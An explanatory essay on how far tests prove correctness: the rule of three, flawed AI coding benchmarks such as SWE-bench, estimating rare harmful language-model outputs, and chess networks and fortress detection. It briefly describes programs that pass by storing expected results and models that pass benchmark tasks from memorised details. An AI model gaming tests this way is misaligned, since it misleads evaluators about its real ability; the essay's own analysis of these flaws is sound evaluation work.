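Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the program fails. A random input passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent random inputs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

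```
(1 − p)^n      =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)  =  ln 0.05  ≈  −3
p              ≈  3/n
```

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 passes and no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass all 300 tests just under 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

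The 95% doesn't mean that a program that passes every test has a 95% chance of failing on less than 1% of inputs. If a company tests 1,000 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about 49 of them will pass all 300 tests, and none of those 49 has a failure rate below 1%. Even with a failure rate below 1%, the routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers could still give wrong results for more than 10^36 inputs.

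The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive. Suppose a booking program fails only for 29 February. That is one day in 1,461, so 300 random dates would miss the fault about 81% of the time. The bound of 1% would still be true, even though every booking for 29 February would fail. A tester who thinks of leap years could find the fault with one test. Tests chosen by hand are often much better than random ones at finding faults of a known type, but the rule doesn't apply to them because nobody knows how the chosen inputs relate to the rest.

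With few tests, even a perfect result proves little. Ten random passes only support a failure rate below 26%.

Related tests give weaker evidence than independent ones. *VeRA* (2026), which uses programs to generate new versions of competition problems, reports that experts checked 209 of these versions and found no errors. If all 209 are independent, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%. But versions of the same problem share the program that computes their answers, so one mistake could affect them all. Counting each of the 149 problem families once raises the bound to 2.0%.

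The rule fails if the program's author knows the tests. A program that stores the 300 expected results passes every test and may fail on everything else. In *VerifierBench*, the models that write the checking programs therefore cannot see the test solutions. Training a model on test results weakens the evidence in a similar way. The tests may also be no more reliable than the programs. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues note in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) that coding models increasingly learn from synthetic data, which includes both solutions and tests.

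### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

The calculation also assumes that every expected result is correct and that the tests cover everything the task requires. AI coding benchmarks have repeatedly had incorrect expected results and incomplete tests.

An early example is HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers later gave it 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. About 11% of the reference solutions were wrong. Larger test sets can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that an extended set rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong.

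In SWE-bench, published in 2023, a model receives the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a user's report of a problem, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests. The patched code has to pass some tests that the original code fails, along with others that check that existing features still work. Many tasks proved unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

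That estimate now looks too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because a good model is more likely to keep failing faulty tasks than sound ones. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are seriously flawed.

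In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asked for a change that would let a drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single problem with a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

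A model can pass such a test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to release notes that mention it. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task text. A model may therefore pass these tasks from memory, or fail them because the test is bad.

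OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. After another audit, the company withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review confirmed serious problems in 27.4% of the tasks and human engineers found them in 34.1%, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones.

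Some of those passes may come from tests that are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Audits that start from failed attempts, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, are poorly suited to finding weak tests, because a weak test tends to produce passes. It is more direct to look for wrong patches that pass. *Checking the Checkers* cites an attack that found such a patch for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch.

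### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can pass fair and thorough tests and still be unfit to use, for example because nobody else can understand it. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

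The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automated tests.

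The maintainers gave different reasons for their decisions. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests rarely measure. The code in this second group may have worked, but passing the tests didn't prove it was ready to merge.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually get to revise a patch after comments. But the maintainers also ignored the lack of new tests in the patches, which works in the models' favor. The most recent model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

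METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches and found this in only one of 27 tasks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, while many of the failed patches in METR's sample were probably wrong. With only 27 tasks, the true share could also be as high as 16%.

### Failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million random tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. Rates this low still matter for a widely used model. A model that handles 100 million requests a day and gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Someone who looks for inputs that trigger the failure can make it happen far more often.

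Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by making the event more common in the test and then correcting for the change. Suppose a program fails only when a random six-digit code is 000000, which happens once in a million. A tester can generate codes in which each digit is 0 half the time, so the failure occurs in one test out of 64. Each 0 is five times as common as normal, so each failure counts as (1/5)^6, or 0.000064, of a failure. In 6,400 tests, about 100 will fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.000064 / 6,400, which is one in a million. But if the faulty code is 739152, the altered generator produces it only once in 34 million tests, and the tester will almost certainly report a failure rate of zero.

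Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such methods could estimate how often a language model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used three small models and eight types of random text. They first ran each model on about four billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

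The importance sampling methods decide which inputs to favour using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the target token's score. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works without finding any input that produces the token. It records the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones.

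As a simplified example, suppose the rare token appears only when two internal signals are high at once, and each is high for one input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each signal will be high about six or seven times, but the two will probably never be high together. Multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of one in 100 million, which is correct if the signals are independent but too low if they tend to be high together.

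Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these experiments, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study activations, because the search for a triggering input can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. The hash's outputs behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one of them is easy to calculate, but importance sampling would never find an input that produces it.

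Many of the estimates were exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for zero, so they corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real safety audit. They propose a measure that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

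Another new method has been proposed that divides a rare event into more common steps. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the sets of activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and continues from those copies. The copies have to resemble activations that real inputs would cause, and the method checks this with a fitted approximation that may be wrong.

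The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and roughly as well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be an advantage in a safety audit.

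Calculation can sometimes replace sampling altogether. If a unit in a network outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs follow a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation through a whole network, layer by layer, by tracking averages, correlations and more complex statistics. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computing. Its advantage grew as events became rarer. These networks had random, untrained weights, though, and training might create structure that the approximations miss.

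*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a language model's full answer to a given request would be harmful. The method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them by how likely the original model was to give them. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 harmless answers would only support a rate below 0.6%, which is 60 times that probability.

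We still don't know which requests people will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each request in a test set is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fits a curve to the highest values, and extends it to predict the worst case among a much larger number of requests. Engineers use past floods in a similar way to estimate the worst flood in a century. The forecast depends on future requests resembling those in the test set, so it could be far too low if someone publishes a new prompt that gets around the model's restrictions and thousands of people copy it.

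## Training an evaluator to score a game position in one pass

Most chess positions have no certificate or answer key. A chess program can search ahead for a few seconds, but it has to repeat the work for every new position. The alternative is to run searches on millions of positions in advance and train a neural network to predict the results. The network then scores a new position in one pass through its layers. The score estimates the result of a search, which is usually itself an estimate, so a high score doesn't prove that a position is won.

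### Turning searches into labels

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built ChessBench, a public dataset for this purpose. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and extracted about 530 million different positions. They then scored every legal move in each position by running Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken 8,864 days if the searches had run one after another.

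Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to win percentages with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

An advantage of one pawn became a label of 59%, three pawns 75%, and nine pawns (about a queen) 96%. If Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the label was 100%, however many moves the mate took.

These labels can be wrong, since 50 milliseconds is a short search. But when the researchers gave Stockfish ten times as long, a small network trained on the new labels was no more accurate on chess puzzles (83.3%, compared with 84.0%).

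Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network gives a probability for each bin instead of predicting the percentage directly. A label of 59.1%, for example, falls in the bin from 58.6% to 59.4%. Training gives some credit for neighbouring bins, so a near miss is penalised less than a large error. To compare moves, the program takes the average over the bins. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a 70% chance of scoring about 95% and a 30% chance of scoring about 5%. The average is 68%, so the program would choose a quiet move with nearly all its probability close to 70%.

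In tests with small networks, predicting bins worked a little better than predicting a single number. The network with bins chose Stockfish's preferred move in 61.8% of positions, compared with 58.9% for the network without them. The number of bins hardly affected accuracy on puzzles, which was 83.0% with 16 bins and 83.7% with 256.

### Scores or copied moves

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict. The first is an action value, which scores a particular move in a position. The second is a state value, which scores the position itself. A program can use state values to play by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leaves the opponent worst off. In the third, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict Stockfish's preferred move instead of a score.

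With labels from the same one million games, the network trained on action values solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the one trained on state values and 65.7% for the one trained to copy moves. However, each position supplies one action value per legal move, so the action-value network had about 30 times as many training examples. When all three had 40 million examples, it no longer outperformed the state-value network. In a tournament, these two networks were 252 and 264 Elo points ahead of the one that copied moves, and the 12-point gap between them was within the margin of error. On the Elo scale, the usual rating scale in chess, a player 400 points stronger should score about 91% of the points.

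A model probably learns more from Stockfish's scores than from copying its moves, because the scores also contain information about the moves Stockfish rejected. A copied move doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game.

The choice of positions mattered even more. The researchers had removed duplicates, so a common opening position counted only once. When they sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, accuracy on puzzles fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They suspect that the repeated openings made the sample less varied.

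### Strong against people, weaker against programs

The largest network had 270 million parameters and solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Just 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. Stockfish, searching for 50 milliseconds per legal move, solved 99.8%.

In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. The researchers used the 2299 rating to set the scale for a tournament they ran, so the network's identical score there doesn't confirm it. Stockfish scored 2711 in that tournament with the same settings it had used to produce the labels.

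Part of the gap between 2895 and 2299 may come from the rating system, since people and programs on Lichess rarely play each other. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. But strong players who reviewed the games found that the network lost most of its games against programs because of one tactical blunder per game. An evaluator can be accurate on average and still lose to an opponent whose search finds the positions it misjudges.

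Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits.

The scores are also less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. Takizawa had a similar concern about evaluation functions in Othello.

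### What "without search" leaves out

Researchers call such programs "searchless" because they don't build a tree of future moves. But to choose a move, the ChessBench program runs its network once for every legal move and compares the scores. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a depth-one search. A policy network needs only one pass, which gives a probability for every legal move.

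Monroe and Chalmers tried both methods with the same network, their 240-million-parameter Chessformer. Choosing a move in one pass gave a rating of 2347 and solved 93.5% of puzzles. Scoring every legal move took roughly 20 times as much computation. It raised the rating by only 38 points, to 2385, but solved 97.6% of puzzles, cutting failures by more than half.

The ChessBench program also relied on Stockfish in some winning positions. Because every forced mate had the label 100%, the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and could draw or even lose. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish also evaluates them as winning.

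The network's input also leaves out earlier positions, which matter because a chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network receives only the current position and a few details such as castling rights and move counters. Its input can therefore be almost identical for a position on its first appearance and the same position about to be repeated for the third time, even if one is winning and the other is a draw. More training can't supply the missing information.

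Ruoss and colleagues handle the simplest case outside the network, by setting a move's score to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. This rule doesn't detect when an opponent will force a repetition a few moves later. The version of the model described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) normally takes the previous seven positions as well as the current one, so its input includes any recent repetitions.

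### How much search adds

The effect of lookahead is easiest to measure by running the same engine with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues did this with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same idea. Both normally combine a policy network and a value network in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play to a new position, scores it with the value network, and updates the average score of every move along the line. Later simulations favour moves with a high policy probability or a good average. At the end, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

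| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Adding search to the value network raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 Elo points and Leela's by 440. With gaps that large, each engine should score more than 90% of the points in games against its own version without search. Search also cut Leela's share of unsolved puzzles from 4.1% to 0.4%. On Lichess, it raised Leela's rating against programs by a smaller 302 points, though that figure rests on fewer than 50 games for each version.

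In a separate timing test, Leela took about as long per move with the value network alone (117 milliseconds) as with 400 simulations (116 milliseconds), because the value version scored the legal moves one at a time. The policy network was much faster, at about 4 milliseconds.

An engine's strength also depends on how it divides its search time. Stockfish scored 2711 when it searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds, and 2935 when it searched each position for 1.5 seconds with no fixed time per move. The total time was about the same, but the second version could spend more of it on promising moves.

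Search can add far more than 400 rating points with enough computation. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 when it played from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The returns diminished, and the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

A better network can sometimes make up for a lack of search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that the network ChessLFM gained about 310 points from search but took 30 times as long per move. Two of the networks trained for that paper beat ChessLFM with search by about 50 to 70 points, without using search themselves.

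### Stronger networks and the results of 2025 and 2026

The Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and learns how strongly each pair of squares should influence each other. This suits chess because a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner, while a piece on the next square may not matter to it. In a small version of the network, this design predicted 59.3% of the training engine's moves, compared with 57.4% for a simpler design. Doubling the size of the network would have helped slightly less than this change in design.

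The training data came from search here too. It consisted of 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself, examining about 600 positions before each move.

| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 6 million parameters, one pass | 2105 | 65.3% | 0.2 billion |
| Chessformer, 240 million, one pass | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
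| Chessformer, 240 million, every legal move | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| ChessBench, 9 million, every legal move | 2007 | 85.5% | 14.2 billion |
| ChessBench, 270 million, every legal move | 2299 | 93.5% | 427 billion |

Monroe and Chalmers conclude that the one-pass Chessformer matches the largest ChessBench network with 30 times less computation. But most of that reduction comes from running the network once instead of about 20 times. When both networks score every legal move, the Chessformer needs only about 1.7 times less computation. It is also doubtful that the two networks tie on puzzles, since Ruoss and colleagues report 95.4% for their network instead of 93.5%. The Chessformer's higher rating is better supported, and it also correctly scored a fortress position as a draw when Stockfish scored it as a win.

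Solving puzzles and winning games are different skills. The smallest Chessformer was rated almost 100 points above the smallest ChessBench network, although its puzzle accuracy was 20 percentage points lower.

These figures are now about two years old. Monroe and colleagues have since added a newer Chessformer to Leela. With it, Leela gained more than 100 points and beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments, but those results include search. Miłosz and colleagues call Leela's released Chessformer the strongest network for play without search. They tried to improve it by training it further on the results of games against itself, in which it chose each move in a single pass. They penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising.

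After about 2,000 training steps, the retrained network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from puzzles that the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the puzzles it had failed, the right move was already its second choice. The new training fixed no failures where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. A version that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains in tactics but lost about 260 rating points.

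The absolute strength of the best searchless network is hard to determine because ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* re-rated the ChessBench networks by playing them against Stockfish. The largest scored 2505 instead of its earlier 2299, and the middle-sized one scored higher, at 2584. Ratings against a single opponent can also mislead. In the same tests, ChessLFM with search was rated about 100 points above the two networks that beat it in direct play.

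Engines that search are still stronger. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a computer rating list in April 2026 had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, though these ratings are on a different scale and can't be compared directly with those above.

Some researchers train the network to do the lookahead itself. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that predicts future moves as well as the next one. It was rated 653 points higher than a network that predicted only the next move, and 542 points higher than one that used a 100-simulation search. Both of those networks were weak, rated 1075 and 1186, so the result doesn't show that this method would beat a well-trained engine with search.

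### Lookahead inside the network

Even a network trained only to choose the next move could have learned to look ahead within its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched for signs of this in one of Leela's policy networks. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

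The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time. They first altered the position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position. A large effect on the output would show that the square held information the network needed.

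Replacing the middle-layer activations of the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, typically lowered the right move's probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle had a smaller effect, comparable to a drop from 50% to 37%. This excludes the altered square and the first move's landing square, which affect the output for obvious reasons.

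In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues blocked a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million connections of this kind. In more than 10% of the puzzles, blocking this one had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict the third move from the network's activations. It found the landing square with 92% accuracy, but only 15% with an untrained copy of the network.

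Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. They don't show that it does this in every position, because the researchers chose difficult puzzles that it had solved. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The tests followed a single line of play, so they can't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network does consider alternatives and can process information up to seven moves ahead, but how far it looks varies greatly between positions.

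Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler components, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. In their main example, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

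The queen needs the support of a bishop on d3. When the researchers blocked the information passing from d3 to h7 in three components, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice those components' normal contribution, although this stronger change may push the network into a state that no real position would produce. In another test, they copied the signal for "defended by an enemy rook" onto h7, as if Black could capture the queen there, and the probability fell to 9.3%.

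The component that detects White's own pawn on g2 probably lowered the network's probability for the mating move. Removing that component raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect, even though the pawn plays no part in the checkmate.

These interventions show that the network uses information about which pieces attack and defend a square. They aren't evidence of deep lookahead, since the game ends after one move, and the detailed results come from a single position. However, Lin and colleagues report another example with the lookahead Jenner and colleagues described. Across a larger set of positions, Lin and colleagues found that the network's two leading moves shared only about 7% of their most influential components on average. This suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel, but a tree search would also have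 to follow the replies to each move and compare the outcomes.

A network can also find the right move internally and then choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of Leela's network would choose. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter move. The signs of lookahead remained. Reducing the weight that a late layer gave to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these solutions. The same change raised accuracy on an ordinary set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

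The network's scores were more reliable than its choice of move in these cases. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it scored the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. Scoring the positions one move ahead would therefore have exposed most of the mistakes.

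## Recognising drawn, hopeless and failed states

Showing that a position is drawn, that a plan can no longer succeed or that a robot can't finish its task requires ruling out every way of making progress. A long search that finds none isn't proof, because one may lie just beyond the point where the search stopped.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a chess position in which one side has far more material but can't break through a correct defence. *Diversifying AI* lists several, including one it calls the Penrose position. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces (K for king, P for pawn) and small letters are Black's (k and p, plus q for queen, r for rook and b for bishop).

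```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White can avoid losing, even though Black is 29 points ahead by Shannon's piece values. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares and can never leave them, while White's king and pawns are all on light squares. If White moves only the king, and only diagonally, no bishop can ever take a pawn, give check or block the king. This separation by square colour is an invariant that a person can check in a minute.

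Stockfish has no such argument. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), putting White's king on d5 instead of e2 makes Stockfish's score even worse for White, although the position is still a draw. With enough extra white bishops to put White ahead in material, Stockfish correctly scores the position as a draw.

Searching deeper helps only slowly. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a line of play may have to run for 100 turns before it reaches a draw. With just two plausible moves per turn, alpha-beta search would examine about 2^50 (10^15) positions even in its best case, unless the program recognised repeated positions. A search that stops before the draw ends at positions where the stronger side still has its extra material, so the score stays high.

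A neural network can sometimes recognise a fortress by its pattern. In one tournament game, Leela escaped from a lost position against Stockfish by building one. Monroe and Chalmers gave a position from that game to their largest Chessformer, which in one pass put the chance of a draw at 76.3%, a loss at 21.5% and a win at 2.2%. It also gave a probability of 92.8% to the only move that holds the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave a score of +7, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate a score of +3 with a better than 99% chance of winning.

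The game ended in a draw, which supports the network's evaluation but doesn't prove it. One striking position is also weak evidence of reliability, since a network that evaluated every blocked position as a draw would have done just as well. A fair test would need to include blocked positions in which one side can force a win.

Monroe and Chalmers made a more careful comparison with another game, in which Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook. The Chessformer gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning. When they removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the estimate fell to 17.1%, even though White now had less material. The network's score evidently depended on the trap as well as on the number of pieces.

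### When a score stops growing

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposed a test for fortresses that works with any engine that searches. In a won position, a deeper search should find more captures, a promotion or eventually checkmate, so the score should grow. In a fortress, the stronger side has nothing more to gain, so the score should level off. Several different moves should also get nearly the same score, because none of them makes progress.

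Guid and Bratko's main example has a queen facing a bishop behind a wall of pawns. Scores from Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, varied by only 0.06 of a pawn over search depths from 2 to 20, counted in single moves by either side. They then took 12 fortresses from a well-known endgame manual and ran Rybka and a second engine, Houdini, on each. In all 12, both engines' scores were practically constant from some depth on.

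The test recognised all 12 fortresses, but these were textbook cases, not a random sample. Even with a random sample, a test that got 12 out of 12 could still miss up to 22% of fortresses, by the same calculation as for software tests. More seriously, the experiment included no won positions for comparison, so it can't show how often a flat score wrongly indicates a fortress.

Guid and Bratko give examples of false alarms. In one position, the leading moves had flat scores at every depth up to 20, yet White could win by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at depth 30, because giving up pawns lowers the score at first. When Rybka was set to compute an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice became its first choice at depth 17. Guid and Bratko therefore suggest checking every move after a flat result and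 looking for one whose score keeps rising, even if it starts well below the others. In their example, checking every move to depth 12 took less than 10 seconds.

The second false alarm came from a flaw in the engine. An older version of Rybka scored every won position with a king and rook against a lone king at 4.92 when it searched at least four moves deep, so it couldn't tell positions close to mate from those far away. With a search depth of 10, it failed to win 19 of 100 games in this ending, which beginners learn to win. A flat score shows that the engine has stopped finding progress, but the cause may be a poor evaluation function rather than a fortress.

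### Positions that a player can never win

A program can guarantee a narrower claim, that a position is unwinnable for one player. Under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player who runs out of time loses, but the game is a draw if the opponent could not give checkmate by any series of legal moves. The series may include terrible moves, so a checkmate counts even if both players must cooperate to reach it. Chess players call such a line a helpmate, and a position without one is unwinnable for the player who would have to give mate.

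The *clean-chess* documentation (dlbbld, 2022) gives an example from a real game. Each side has a king and five pawns. White's pawns are on a3, b4, d3, e4 and g4, and Black's are on a4, b5, d4, e5 and g5, so every pawn directly faces an enemy pawn. To get through, White's king would have to cross the fourth row at c4, f4 or h4, but Black's pawns guard all three squares. White's pawns guard every gap in the fifth row in the same way. Neither king can reach a square from which it could capture a pawn, so neither player can ever give checkmate.

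A chess player who runs out of time draws instead of losing if the opponent could not checkmate by any sequence of legal moves. Chess servers long applied this rule only in simple cases, because checking it in general was thought too hard. *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* (Ambrona, 2022) presents an algorithm that does the general check quickly by combining a static test with a search.

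The static test examines the position without playing out games, and deliberately overestimates which squares each piece could ever reach. If the intended winner couldn't give mate even with this extra freedom, no real sequence of moves can lead to mate. This handles locked positions like the one above. A short search handles positions with few possible continuations, such as when a player has only a couple of forced moves left before losing the last useful piece. A Lichess forum thread, *unwinnability analyzer*, describes these as the two usual kinds of unwinnable position, but includes a case that mixes them. In that case, Black could open the locked position with a capture, but this would leave White without a legal move, so the game would end in a draw.

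The quick version of the program stops at this point and reports any unresolved position as "probably winnable". The full version keeps searching until it finds a helpmate, proves that none exists or reaches a limit on the number of positions. In dlbbld's version, the limit is 500,000 positions, which takes about a minute to reach, and the program then reports "undetermined".

When the full version returns a "winnable" verdict, the helpmate serves as a certificate that anyone can play through to confirm the checkmate. Trusting an "unwinnable" verdict means relying on the algorithm's correctness proof and on the code. A reviewer found a gap in an earlier version of one of Ambrona's proofs, and Ambrona repaired it before publication.

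Ambrona's *D3-Chess* reports that by November 2025 the program had checked the timeouts in a Lichess database of more than 7.3 billion games. It found 184,936 games, about one in 39,000, in which a player lost on time although the opponent could never have given checkmate.

The current version, CHA-Solver, averages 33 microseconds per position for the full search and 1.4 microseconds for the quick check. On the timeouts from 10 million games, the two agreed on every unwinnable position. This agreement may partly reflect tuning, since Ambrona improved the quick check over several versions until it found every such game in the same database.

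According to its documentation, CHA-Solver has resolved every known legal position, but nobody has proved that it will resolve every possible one within its limits. The 2022 paper goes further and describes the algorithm as complete. If the program fails to resolve a position, it gives no verdict, so it never gives a wrong one.

### Unwinnable and drawn are different claims

The Penrose position is a draw with best play, but either side could still win if the other makes a mistake. If White captures a rook, the wall opens and Black's queen gets out. If Black ignores the white pawn on c6, it reaches the last row in two moves and gives checkmate.

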